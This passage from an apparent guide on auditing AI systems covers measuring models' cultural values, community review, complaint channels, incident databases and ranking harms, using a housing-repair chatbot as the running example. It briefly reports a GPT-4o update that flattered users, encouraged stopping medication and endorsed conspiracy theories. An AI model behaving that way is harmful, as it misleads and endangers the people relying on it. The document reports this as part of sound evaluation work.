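Each σ is a standard deviation, a measure of spread. σ_seed is the spread of a model's answers when the researchers ran the same prompt ten times. σ_prompt is the spread across 30 prompts, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. σ_culture is the spread between the models' average answers. If these spreads are 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0, the ratio is (0.3 + 0.9) / 1.0 = 1.2. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences between models and might hide them.

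Across 12 models and 10 questions, noise exceeded signal in 49 of 117 model-question pairs (42%) and was more than twice as large in 14. The other three pairs had no ratio because the model refused to answer. The abortion question was the least reliable. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units, about the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in the original study, but hardly moved Qwen2.5-3B.

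The lean towards Western values held up in this test, but the models' precise positions did not. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four from China, all landed in the self-expression half. Those ten ranged from −1.72 to 3.96 on the axis from traditional to secular, so they had little in common apart from the lean towards self-expression. A claim that a certain model "thinks like a Finn" means very little if a friendlier prompt could have moved it to another part of the map.

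The ratio also has a weakness, because its "signal" is the spread between models, not between countries. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer, the signal would be tiny and the ratio high, even though all of them were far from Jordan. A high ratio is therefore a reason not to call one model more Western than another, but it isn't evidence against a Western lean they all share. Nine of the 12 models were also small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the rest are no longer the latest. Larger models could be unstable too. GPT-4o had more noise than signal on six of the ten questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings.

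Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English, so their results can't show whether the Chinese models would lean the same way in Chinese. They sensibly advise researchers to publish the spread along with the position. They also advise dropping questions with a ratio above 1, but questions about abortion and national pride would often be among the first dropped, and cultures differ a great deal on both. An owner should keep such questions and report the answers as unstable.

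The way researchers collect a model's answers also affects how closely those answers seem to match a population's. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 survey questions to four small models and measured how far their answers were from those of real populations. On this measure, Americans and Britons are 0.009 apart, and Germans and Iranians 0.069. One Mistral model was 0.022 from Americans when Libovický drew many random answers from it, and 0.188 when it always chose the most likely next word. Depending on this setting, the same model's answers could resemble a Western country's or seem further from Americans' answers than Iranians' are. Libovický recommends at least 100 random answers per question, while most earlier studies used ten or fewer.

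Averages can also make a model look more like a population than it is. A model can match the American average on each question and still combine its answers in ways that few Americans would. People's answers to one question tend to correlate with their answers to others, and Libovický compared these correlations in models and in people. Every model's pattern of correlations differed more from the human patterns than any two countries' patterns differed from each other.

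### Testing with scenarios

A scenario describes a situation and asks the model what to do, which is closer to real use than a question about the importance of God. The GYROval benchmark, published in September 2026, contains 224 scenarios. Each offers two reasonable courses of action, such as one that respects authority and one that favours personal choice, and a model's score is the share of its choices on one side. The scenarios cover seven topics and four roles: the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf or judges someone else's behaviour. Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models, 11 of them also in Russian, to see whether the models' ranking stayed the same when the topic, role or language changed.

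The models' rankings held to a degree when the language, topic or role changed. Didenko and colleagues compared the rankings using a correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Between English and Russian, the correlation was 0.90 on the axis from obedience to personal freedom and 0.79 on the religious–secular axis. The averages on the same axes were 0.59 and 0.41 between topics, and 0.65 and 0.35 between roles. The top and bottom of the ranking were fairly stable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, but T-Lite, a model in the middle, moved from 19th place to 4th on one axis.

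On average, models chose the freer or more secular option 57% of the time when acting as agents and 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour. An owner whose chatbot has started booking appointments as well as giving advice should therefore test it again in the new role.

GYROval's stable rankings and Nguyen and Ahmad's noisy positions conflict less than they seem to. Didenko and colleagues never varied the wording of their prompts, which was a major source of noise in Nguyen and Ahmad's study. They also showed the two options in a fixed order. The freer or more secular option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify it, so a model that tends to pick the second option would look liberal on every topic and in every role. A pilot found no substantial effect of order, but the researchers didn't keep its details. There is reason to doubt that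 result, because Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, found that order affected the choices of all 18 model set-ups for which they had enough data.

GYROval can help an owner choose between a model at the top of the ranking and one at the bottom. It doesn't show whether either model suits a community, because nobody has asked people to respond to the scenarios.

### Why survey answers may not predict behaviour

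Researchers trust surveys of people partly because the answers correlate with what people do. Tao and colleagues warned against assuming the same of language models, as did Libovický. For example, a model may agree in a survey that elders deserve respect and still write a letter that offends an elder.

Chetvergov and colleagues tested whether models favour the same values when assessed in different ways, using 35 set-ups of various models and 5,144 situations. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, and wrote their own. The researchers ranked the values favoured in each task and compared the rankings. Ratings matched choices fairly well (a typical correlation of 0.73) but matched the models' own writing less well (0.43). Results from a standard values questionnaire had almost no relation to what the models wrote (0.04, in the 14 set-ups with enough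 data).

Some of that gap is probably measurement error, because programs had to infer the values from the text and often disagreed with each other. Even three human annotators agreed only moderately. The result doesn't prove that questionnaires are unrelated to behaviour, but an owner has no good reason to rely on one. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) lists earlier studies that also found large differences between models' stated values and their choices.

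If owners tell a model to play a member of the community and judge the outputs, its judgments may be unreliable. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that models were consistently worse at choosing the action that fits a value when they played someone who holds it than when they only had to identify the action.

People's priorities depend on the situation as well. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) found that questionnaires only weakly predicted which values participants prioritized in concrete cases. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on questions of law and rights (0.201 against 0.153), but much less on personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361). So even a perfect survey wouldn't give an owner one list of a community's values to match in every situation.

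### Writing scenarios locally

The best scenarios for an owner come from the requests its users make, in the language they use. Translating an English test is quicker, but the translation keeps the original setting. Teachers in Hawaiʻi complained about standardised tests that mention snow days and basements, which their pupils had never come across. GYROval's Russian version has the same limit, because it shows the effect of changing the language but keeps the same situations.

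People from the community should write the test scenarios, or at least rewrite them. The system should answer in its own words, with the same instructions and role it has in actual use. Each scenario needs several wordings and repeated runs. If the test uses fixed options, half of the runs should show them in reverse order.

Before anyone reads the answers, the writers should note what a good answer must include and what it must avoid. Without this list, reviewers easily overlook omissions. For the question about Cook, the list would include the attempted kidnapping and the diseases. A reviewer in London could then notice if an answer left them out, although only someone who knows the history could have written the list.

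### The Hawaiʻi workshops

Zhao and colleagues studied what community members would need to do this work themselves. In March 2025 they held four one-hour workshops with 22 teachers at two public elementary schools on Oʻahu, one of which has a programme taught entirely in Hawaiian. A local education organisation helped recruit the teachers, who each received a $40 gift card. The teachers described how they used AI and what worried them, then reacted to prepared outputs, including the pineapple puzzle, a chat with a simulated Captain Cook, and a picture of an ʻohe kāpala, a bamboo stamp for decorating cloth. Finally, they designed tools for finding bad outputs. Three researchers sorted the transcripts and sketches into themes.

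All but one of the teachers had used AI, 15 of them in their teaching, and half had seen biased outputs. Besides the failures in the table above, they noticed that AI pictures of a Hawaiian classroom showed only Polynesian children, though the islands' schools are very mixed. They also noticed that AI often presents Hawaiian culture as something from the past, and one teacher said the classroom looked as if it were from the 1980s.

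Many of the teachers wanted to see an answer's sources. For Hawaiian stories and proverbs, an ordinary citation wouldn't be enough. There is often no single correct version, so people judge an interpretation by who gave it and who taught that person, and the teachers wanted to be able to trace that lineage. Others wanted a display of the perspectives that an answer includes and leaves out, or a bright warning that pupils could also use to report bias.

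The researchers combined these ideas into a design for a browser extension with a shared database of reports. Teachers unsure about an output could pass it to someone with more knowledge. The database would stay on local computers, because participants feared that outsiders would misuse Hawaiian material. The workshops didn't agree on who should run it. One favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school.

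Nobody has built the extension, so there is no evidence yet that it would catch more problems than a shared spreadsheet. The teachers were volunteers from two schools on one island, and the study didn't include pupils or cultural practitioners. Each workshop began with a short talk that covered AI's biases, which may have influenced what the teachers mentioned afterwards.

The study is more convincing about differences within a community, because showing them doesn't take a large sample. In one workshop, the teachers had never heard of the ʻohe kāpala, so they couldn't tell that the picture was wrong. Some teachers in the same workshop saw no bias in the pineapple puzzle, which most participants found offensive. Help from someone who knows the object would address the first problem but not the second, because a teacher can know about pineapples and still disagree that the puzzle is offensive.

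Zhao and colleagues planned to build a general cultural auditing tool but dropped the idea after the workshops. An owner should be wary of buying one too. The teachers mostly wanted help with their own decisions, such as whether to use a lesson plan, and few were interested in improving the AI companies' products. An owner that asks a community to review outputs should therefore give its members the results in a form they can use, as well as paying them.

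### How many reviewers

Two well-known tests of cultural knowledge, BLEnD and CulturalBench, each used five people per question, according to Didenko and colleagues. CulturalBench kept a question only if at least four of them agreed on it. That rule suits facts, but it would miss most offence. If 30% of a community would find an output offensive, the chance that at least four of five randomly chosen reviewers object is only 3%, while the chance that at least one does is 83%.

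If p is the share of the community that would object and n the number of reviewers, the chance of hearing at least one objection is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Share who would object | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 9 reviewers | 29 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 30% | 66% | 83% | 96% | over 99% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 61% | 95% |

The calculation assumes that the owner picks reviewers at random and that they judge independently, so nine members of the same church would be much less useful than the table suggests. Five reviewers are a reasonable start for ordinary outputs, but nine are better for sensitive topics. Small minorities within the community need reviewers of their own, since even nine randomly chosen people will often include nobody who shares their view.

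Most organisations can afford this work. If five people each read 300 outputs and spend two minutes on each, they need 50 hours in total. The owner should pay them as it pays other experts.

### A protocol

The numbers in this table are a starting point, which an owner should adjust to the harm at stake.

| Failure | Method | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | Check each claim against sources the community trusts | Two people who know the subject, and a third if they disagree |
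| Stereotype | Produce at least 100 outputs from plain prompts, and count how often features such as hula skirts appear | Five people choose the features, and then one person can count |
| Breach of a norm | Review real outputs, sampled separately for each language, and answers to local scenarios | Five fluent speakers of different ages, or nine for topics such as death, religion and sex |
| Outside values | Compare answers to local scenarios with the list written beforehand | Nine people, including some who often disagree with their community's leaders |

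A survey projection isn't in the table, because it can't show that a system passes. At most it can suggest topics for the scenarios.

The record has to preserve disagreement, which an average would hide. Suppose ten reviewers rate the harm of an output from 0 to 10. Eight give it 1 and two give it 9, for an average of 2.6. Another output gets six 3s and four 2s, and its average is also 2.6. The second output mildly annoys everyone. The first may do serious harm to a few people, or those two reviewers may be the only ones who recognised a sacred design. The following steps keep the two cases apart:

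1. Each reviewer works alone and chooses one of the four failures, "no problem" or "I can't judge". They rate the harm and give the reason in a sentence.
2. The assessor reports how many people chose each answer. "I can't judge" never counts as "no problem", and those outputs go to someone with more knowledge.
3. Reviewers discuss the outputs on which they differ. They may change their ratings, but the record keeps the original ones too.
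4. The assessor notes whether the split follows something like age, dialect or length of residence, if reviewers have agreed to share this and nobody could identify them from it.
5. The owner writes down what it decided, which view it followed and why.

The owner should also set a rule in advance for when it must act. For example, if two of nine reviewers rate the harm at 7 or more, the owner must either change the output or explain publicly why not. If some reviewers want an answer that would violate other people's rights, the written minimum takes priority.

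An entry for the pineapple puzzle might read "six stereotype, two no problem, one can't judge", followed by the reasons. The owner doesn't need to decide who is right, because switching to taro takes nothing away from the two who saw no problem. The answer about Cook is harder. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating the erasure of history as a mere difference of perspective, so the system should state the kidnapping attempt and the diseases as facts. It can then describe how people disagree about Cook's legacy.

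## Learning from affected people: consultation, complaints and incident reports

Community reviewers and test prompts cover only the outputs that an assessor thinks to examine, and many people harmed by a system never see its outputs. Suppose a housing company uses a chatbot to answer tenants' questions and decide how urgent their repair requests are. A tenant reports mould in a bedroom, and the chatbot politely marks the job as routine. The baby who sleeps in that room is exposed to the mould but has never used the chatbot. If the same thing happens across an estate, tenants may stop reporting damp and the buildings will decay, which an assessor could not see from any single conversation.

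People also report harms that nobody thought to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained online that it encouraged people to stop taking their medication and agreed with conspiracy theories, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that news of this fault spread easily on social media because it affected almost everyone and produced funny or shocking examples. News of a fault that affects a few hundred tenants with damp bedrooms will not spread as widely.

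Automatic monitoring also misses many incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in running services, which software can often detect. The share that only people notice is probably higher for harm to rights.

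### Consulting the people affected

To identify the people affected, the owner can follow one decision from start to finish and list everyone it affects. For the repair chatbot, that includes tenants, their families, the neighbour below a leak, and the advice workers who deal with the consequences. In HUDERIA, the Council of Europe suggests including people at disproportionate risk, people especially vulnerable to the harm, and people with little influence over the system. A tenant who doesn't read the company's language and fears eviction may belong to all three groups.

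A public meeting mostly attracts people with time and confidence. The owner should instead draw a random sample from its own records, such as repair requests marked as routine, and invite those tenants individually. It also needs to use clinics, food banks and tenants' unions to find people who gave up before making a request and so aren't in its records. Someone from outside the company should do the interviews, with an interpreter if necessary, and should not tell the landlord who said what.

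About 30 randomly chosen tenants will very probably include someone with an experience that 10% of tenants share. That is enough to discover a problem, but not to measure how common it is.

The owner should pay all participants the same rate for their time, plus travel and childcare. If any of them receive benefits, it should first check that the payment won't reduce those benefits. Before the interviews, it should tell participants which decisions are still open. Afterwards, it should publish a list of the main points they raised, with what it changed in response to each or why it changed nothing. Participants should see the list before it is published so they can correct any errors.

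### Can other people speak for benefit recipients?

Consultation is slow, and an owner may hope that a public opinion survey or its own staff can stand in for the people affected. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, tested how well people can stand in for those affected. Their three online studies, led from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, involved 3,249 people in the United States and Britain.

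In two of the studies, participants read about AI systems that decided benefit claims faster than public servants but usually rejected more valid claims. They marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some answered for themselves, while others had to answer as they thought the other group would, claimants for non-claimants and non-claimants for claimants.

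| | United States, February 2022 | Britain, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987, of whom 20% were claimants | 1,462, of whom 48% claimed Universal Credit |
| Extra wrongful rejections people accepted for a decision one week faster | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Claimants' willingness to let AI decide, compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
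| Non-claimants' guesses about claimants | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
| Claimants' guesses about non-claimants | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low, within the range of chance |

In Britain, participants earned a small bonus for each guess within five points of the other group's average, so the errors are unlikely to be due to lack of effort. Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they knew a claimant or had once claimed other benefits themselves.

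The error of four to six points out of 100 was about as large as the real difference between claimants and non-claimants. American non-claimants in effect assumed that claimants felt as they did, and British non-claimants allowed for only about a quarter of the difference. An owner that asks the general public to imagine being a claimant will therefore learn mostly what the public thinks.

The evidence that claimants understand other people better is weaker. American claimants made nearly the same mistake in reverse, so the claim depends mainly on the British result. In the remaining study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants judged fairly well how much speed matters to non-claimants, but underestimated how much accuracy matters to them by 8 points. Claimants themselves gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, which matters because speed is the usual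 argument for using AI in benefits.

Telling some British participants that claimants could appeal to a human had no statistically significant effect on their preferences, although the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a summary for the public, says that it slightly increased trust. All the systems were hypothetical and the participants came from an online panel, so the results don't show what DWP's own claimants want, but they do give DWP a good reason to ask them. A standing group, such as Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients, lets a system's owner ask again after each change.

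### A complaint channel that people can use

People can complain at any time, without waiting for the owner to consult them. Shift lists the eight criteria that the UN Guiding Principles set for an effective complaint channel. *Improving accountability and access to remedy for victims* (2020), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), turns them into practical tests. The table applies them to the repair chatbot, with example time limits.

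| Criterion | What it means | What the housing company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | The people it serves trust it | Tenants help design the channel, and nobody from the repairs department runs it |
| Accessible | People know about it and can get help to use it | A free phone number appears in every chatbot reply and every stairwell, in the tenants' languages, and relatives and neighbours may complain too |
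| Predictable | Each stage has a known time frame | Staff reply within two days if someone's health is at risk, and decide within 14 |
| Equitable | Complainants have the information and advice they need | The tenant gets a copy of the conversation, the urgency grade and the name of a free adviser |
| Transparent | Complainants hear about progress, and the public can see how the channel performs | The company publishes how many complaints it received, rejected and upheld, and why it rejected some |
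| Rights-compatible | Outcomes respect human rights | No tenant has to accept a rent rebate in place of a habitable bedroom |
| A source of continuous learning | Complaints help to prevent further harm | One person reads all the complaints together each month and can order a test of the chatbot |
| Based on dialogue | Both sides look for a solution they can agree on | If they can't agree, an independent body decides |

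The last row reflects a warning in the *Guiding principles on business and human rights* that a company can't legitimately decide the outcome of a complaint against itself alone. The commentary in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 29* says the company also may not use the complaints channel to keep people out of court.

OHCHR also tells operators to assess the risk of retaliation. Tenants may fear losing their homes if they complain. The company can promise in writing that no one will lose their home for complaining, and check a year later whether complainants received eviction notices more often than other tenants.

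OHCHR found in 2020 that few of the non-state complaint channels it examined were fulfilling their role, and that the remedies they offered were usually partial at best. A survey in *FLARE-AI* (2026) found that channels for reporting faults in AI were hard to find, unclear about what they cover and inconsistent in the information they require.

Organisations can easily fail to learn from complaints, because each one can be closed without anyone looking for a pattern. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes how this could happen with one municipal algorithm. Each complaint went to the caseworker responsible for that case, and according to the documentation, nobody tracked error metrics. Even if caseworkers settled every complaint correctly, the developers might never learn that the algorithm kept making the same mistake.

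### What few complaints can mean

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) lists several AI policy documents in North Carolina that specify no way for an individual to complain. Even where people can complain, most harm goes unreported. Suppose the chatbot gives 1,000 tenants the wrong urgency grade. If 30% of them realise it, 20% of those know where to complain, and 25% of those dare to, the company receives 15 complaints. It might receive the same number if the chatbot were nearly perfect and 15 tenants had misunderstood it.

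An owner can tell these situations apart in several ways:

- Ask a random sample of people who received a wrong result whether they noticed, knew about the channel and used it.
- Send test complaints by phone and in several languages, and record how many get a useful answer.
- Compare complaints with known errors. If the chatbot makes twice as many mistakes in Somali as in English but Somali speakers complain half as often, the channel is failing them.
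- Compare the complaints with cases that an outside organisation has recorded.

Comparing the company's complaints with the tenants' union's records can also give a rough estimate of the total number of cases. Suppose the company has 40 complaints about wrong grades, the union has recorded 50 cases, and 10 appear on both lists. The company has heard of one in five of the union's cases (10 / 50). If it hears of the same share of all cases, its 40 complaints suggest a total of about 200 (40 × 50 / 10). Epidemiologists call this method capture–recapture. It assumes that tenants who complain to the company are as likely to go to the union as other affected tenants. Confident tenants probably do both, so the real total would be higher than 200. Matching the lists also requires the tenants' consent.

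Complaints are likely to rise after the owner of an AI system advertises its complaints channel. The owner should tell managers to expect this, or they may conclude that the system has got worse and stop advertising the channel.

### What incident databases collect

Owners can also learn from harm that similar systems have done elsewhere. The three best-known public databases are listed below with their sizes. The figure for AIAAIC is the number of entries that *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) analysed. The other sizes come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

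| Database | What it collects | Where entries come from | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | Contributors submit mostly news articles, and human editors check them | 1,460 incidents |
| AIAAIC Repository | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation | Media reports and submissions from the public | 1,478 entries |
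| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Events in which AI led to harm, and hazards that could plausibly do so | Software gathers news from around the world, and language models sort it | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

The OECD monitor is larger partly because it groups articles within a four-day window, so a report published a week after the others can become a separate incident. The AIID avoids many duplicates but depends on a small group of people. 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions.

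All three rely heavily on the press, which favours sudden, dramatic events. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that large, English-speaking AI companies are overrepresented. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes, a harm that would probably never appear in any of the three. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found none that included a child's own account. It also warns that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, are probably undercounted.

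Press attention also changes over time. When AI is in the news, journalists report more incidents, but as AI becomes routine, they may ignore events that once made headlines. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says underreporting is probably by far the larger effect.

A single article can also distort a count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for incidents in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They counted two harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all the increase came from two entries that described a general problem, one based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. In the OECD monitor, matching entries rose from 8 to 77. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, only one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Owners should therefore use these databases to find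 new things to test, not to estimate how often harm occurs.

### Separating harm from exposure

Even an accurate count of reports doesn't show whether a system is becoming more dangerous, because it also depends on how many people use the system and how many of those harmed report it:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

Reports per conversation can fall while harms per conversation rise, if people report a smaller share of the harms. Suppose reports about a chatbot double from 100 to 200 a year while its use triples from 1 million to 3 million conversations. Reports per million conversations fall from 100 to 67. But if people reported 10% of harms in the first year and only 5% in the second, the number of harms rose from 1,000 to 4,000, and harms per million conversations rose by a third, from 1,000 to 1,333. In this example, the rate of harm rises if the share of harms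 reported falls by more than a third.

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm separately from exposure, which means the opportunities for harm to occur, such as the number of relevant conversations. Comparing the estimates from two periods gives one of four results, or "unclassifiable" if the data are too weak.

| | Harm per exposure is rising | Harm per exposure is falling |
|---|---|---|
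| Exposure is rising | Escalating: respond urgently | Mitigating: keep watching closely |
| Exposure is falling | Concentrating: protect those still exposed | Receding: continue as before |

Their main example is conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of about 4 million such conversations in 2024, and in 4 million of about 12 million in 2025. The failure rate fell from 60% to 33%, which makes the trend "mitigating". But the number of bad responses rose by 1.6 million, so an owner who reads only the label would miss a growing harm.

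The estimate also relies heavily on OpenAI's published figures. For lack of better data, the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a share of bad responses, which they derived from those figures and applied to every chatbot. Dividing harm by exposure gives back that share, so the fall reflects OpenAI's assessment of its own models, and incident reports had little influence on it. The method works better for a system's owner, who knows how many people use the system and can measure harm independently by reviewing a random sample of outputs.

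### What counts as one incident

Counting incidents also requires a definition, and Sidhu and colleagues found that existing definitions differ. Suppose an update makes the repair chatbot mark 400 reports of mould as routine over six months, and nobody becomes seriously ill. The AIID could include this as a near harm. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, though a violation of human rights would count as harm. AIAAIC's definition describes a "sudden" event that becomes public, which doesn't fit a slow fault that only the company knows about. Legal definitions, which decide what owners must report to authorities, are mostly narrower still.

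It is also unclear whether this is one incident or 400. Sidhu and colleagues list these open problems: when an incident begins and ends, whether repeats of the same failure count separately, and how to count harm spread across many people or many deployments of one model. The European Commission's reporting template asks for an incident's end date, but this could mean either the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

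An owner can avoid most of these problems by recording the facts separately: one fault, 400 requests, the number of people in those homes, and the dates when the fault began, staff noticed it, engineers fixed it and the last family got its repair. Anyone can then count the incident under their own definition. The owner should log near misses in the same way. Aviation and other high-risk industries routinely do this, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for near misses in AI.

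### When to open an inquiry

A first inquiry may take only a few days, so it shouldn't require much evidence. Pooling reports until a pattern shows, as Dai and colleagues propose, is reasonable for minor harms, but an owner shouldn't wait for a second child to fall ill. The rules might look like this:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| One credible report of serious or irreversible harm | Open an inquiry the same day |
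| One report that fits an error or disparity already visible in the monitoring data | Open an inquiry within a week |
| Three similar reports within three months from people who don't know each other | Open an inquiry within a week |
| Far more complaints on one subject than usual | Open an inquiry within a week |
| A public incident involving the same model or a similar use | Test the owner's system for the same fault within two weeks |

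For the fourth rule, the owner needs to know how many complaints are usual. If the owner normally gets two complaints a month about wrong grades, and they arrive independently, six or more would arrive by chance in only about 1.7% of months. If use of the chatbot has doubled, the usual number of complaints doubles too.

Agreement between different channels is stronger evidence than more reports through one channel, because each channel misses different things. But normal monitoring data don't justify dismissing a complaint, since the complaint may concern something the owner doesn't measure.

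### Tracing a harm to its cause

Suppose a family waits six weeks for someone to deal with the mould, and the baby goes to hospital with breathing problems. Before anyone changes the chatbot, the company should save the conversation, the version of the model and its instructions, the urgency grade, what staff saw and did, and the rules in force at the time. Public reports rarely contain this much detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that incident databases mostly hold high-level information. The AI Incident Database, for example, attributed one chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias", which is too general for an engineer to work out what to fix.

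With those records, the company can test three possible causes:

- **The system.** Staff send the same request to the same version 20 times, then change one detail at a time, such as the language or the mention of a baby. If the chatbot usually marks serious mould as routine, the system is at fault.
- **The people who use it.** The chatbot may have marked the job as urgent, and a clerk may have downgraded it to meet a target. Staff can check how often clerks change a grade, and ask several clerks to grade the same requests without seeing the chatbot's answer.
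- **The policy.** The company asks whether the baby would still have become ill if the chatbot and the clerk had done exactly what it wanted. If its rules allow six weeks for urgent mould, a more accurate chatbot would not have helped.

Sometimes the harm comes from the decision to use a system rather than from a particular mistake it makes. Dai and colleagues mention one such case from the AI Incident Database (AIID), in which police in New Orleans used banned facial recognition software.

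Many harms have more than one cause, so the company should look at similar cases and estimate how many each change would have prevented. Out of 40 families who became ill, a correct grade from the chatbot might have protected 10, a clerk who did not change the grade 6, and a shorter deadline 30. These numbers add up to more than 40 because some families would have been protected by either of two changes. The deadline is then the main cause, even if all 40 families complained about the chatbot.

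## Ranking harms and choosing a response

A housing company that has traced several harms to its repair chatbot may have enough staff to deal with only a few at once. It has to decide which to tackle first and how drastic each response should be. These decisions are hard to make calmly during an incident, so the company should write down rules for making them in advance, as it does with thresholds.

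### Four measures of a harm

Under the UN Guiding Principles, a harm's severity depends on its "scale, scope and irremediable character", according to the official commentary in Shift's *Pillar 2*. HUDERIA uses the same three measures (the last under the name "reversibility") and adds probability as a separate measure.

| Measure | Question | Mould reports that the chatbot marks as routine |
|---|---|---|
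| Scale | How serious is the harm for a person who suffers it? | Damp can make a baby seriously ill |
| Scope | How many people does it affect, and for how long? | Everyone in the homes behind 400 requests, over six months |
| Reversibility | How far can they get back to where they were before? | Builders can dry a room, but damage to lungs may last |
| Probability | How likely is the harm? | It is already happening |

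In its sample scoring guide, BSR measures scope as a share of "the relevant population", so the score depends on which population the assessor picks. Suppose a fault affects all 200 Somali-speaking tenants of a landlord with 20,000 tenants. Scope gets the lowest score if the assessor counts all tenants (1% affected) and the highest if the assessor counts only Somali speakers (100% affected). The Council of Europe asks assessors to consider how exposed particular groups are, so the record should contain both figures.

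BSR's guide also counts irreversibility twice. It gives "irreversible" harm the top score for scale, and it separately scores whether a remedy is possible. An owner that adopts the guide should define the top level of scale by seriousness alone, for example as death, grave injury or loss of liberty.

Even with clear definitions, people score the same harm differently. At the symposium where BSR described its work for Google, small groups assessed a journalist's use of a language model to report on COVID-19. According to the National Academies proceedings, one group thought the harm from false health information could rarely be remedied, while another thought a remedy might be possible. One participant said these differences made it hard to reach a balanced evaluation.

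### Two rules that disagree

The following example is invented. Each score runs from 1 to 5, and a high reversibility score means the harm is hard to reverse.

| | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | The chatbot marks a faulty boiler as routine, and carbon monoxide poisons the tenants | The chatbot gives the wrong date for a repair visit, and tenants wait at home for nothing |
| Scale | 5 | 2 |
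| Scope | 1 | 5 |
| Reversibility | 5 | 2 |
| Probability | 2 | 5 |
| All four multiplied | 50 | 100 |
| Severity alone (the first three multiplied) | 25 | 20 |

The company deals with the missed visits first if it multiplies all four scores, but with the boilers first if it ranks harms by severity and uses probability only to separate harms of similar severity.

Multiplication uses all the information, anyone can check it, and it fits the risk registers that large companies already keep, which is why BSR uses five-point scales. It also takes into account how many people are harmed. Thousands of tenants who lose a morning's pay have suffered a real harm, and a rule that meant this harm was never addressed would be hard to defend.

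But the scores only label levels, so a harm with a scale of 5 isn't necessarily two and a half times as bad as one with a scale of 2. Even for probability, which can be measured, the scores aren't proportional. BSR's lowest level covers chances of up to 10% and its highest covers 90% to 100%, so the middle of the highest level is 19 times as likely as the middle of the lowest, but its score is only five times as high.

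Suppose the scores in the example stand for two people who each have a 25% chance of dying and 10,000 tenants who each have a 95% chance of losing a morning. The company is then comparing 0.5 expected deaths with 9,500 expected lost mornings. Multiplying the scores treats the lost mornings as twice as important, and nobody has had to defend that judgement or even notice it.

Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company that can't do everything at once should start with the harms that are most severe, or that delay would make impossible to remedy. The reasoning is that rights protect individuals, so a tenant's claim not to be poisoned doesn't get weaker when many other tenants have a smaller complaint.

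Ranking by severity first has its own problems. Almost any chatbot could conceivably contribute to a death, so staff could spend years on remote possibilities while common harms continue. Mild harms can also build up, as BSR warns about repeated stereotypes. The rule is also incomplete until the owner says how to combine the three parts of severity. If harm B's scale were 3 instead of 2, multiplying the three scores would put it ahead of harm A, by 30 to 25, but adding them would still put harm A ahead, by 11 to 10.

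The Council of Europe leaves this choice to users but suggests that any method account for both severe harms to a few people and mild harms to many.

An owner with limited staff will deal with some harms before others, whether or not it has a rule for ranking them. Backer (2026), in a chapter on the UN Guiding Principles, quotes a more basic objection to ranking, that rights are universal and indivisible, so "a prioritization is not possible". But ranking harms decides the order of the work. It doesn't make the right to social security less of a right than the right to life, and a harm at the bottom of the list still needs a response.

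Severity first is the better default, provided that the owner guards against its weaknesses:

1. A harm that could kill, seriously injure or violate an absolute right goes to the top as soon as there is credible evidence that the system could cause it. A real case, a failed test or the same fault in a similar system is enough, but a scenario that someone has merely imagined is not.
2. Next come harms that are getting harder to reverse. A tenant who faces eviction next week because of a wrong record comes before one who lost the same amount of money last year.
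3. The owner ranks the rest by scale, then by reversibility and scope, and uses probability to separate harms that are still close.
4. A fixed share of staff time, such as a fifth, goes to mild harms that affect many people.

Ranking harms matters only when a company doesn't have enough staff or money to address them all at once. If an engineer can correct the wrong dates in an hour, the company should do it that day, even if other harms rank higher.

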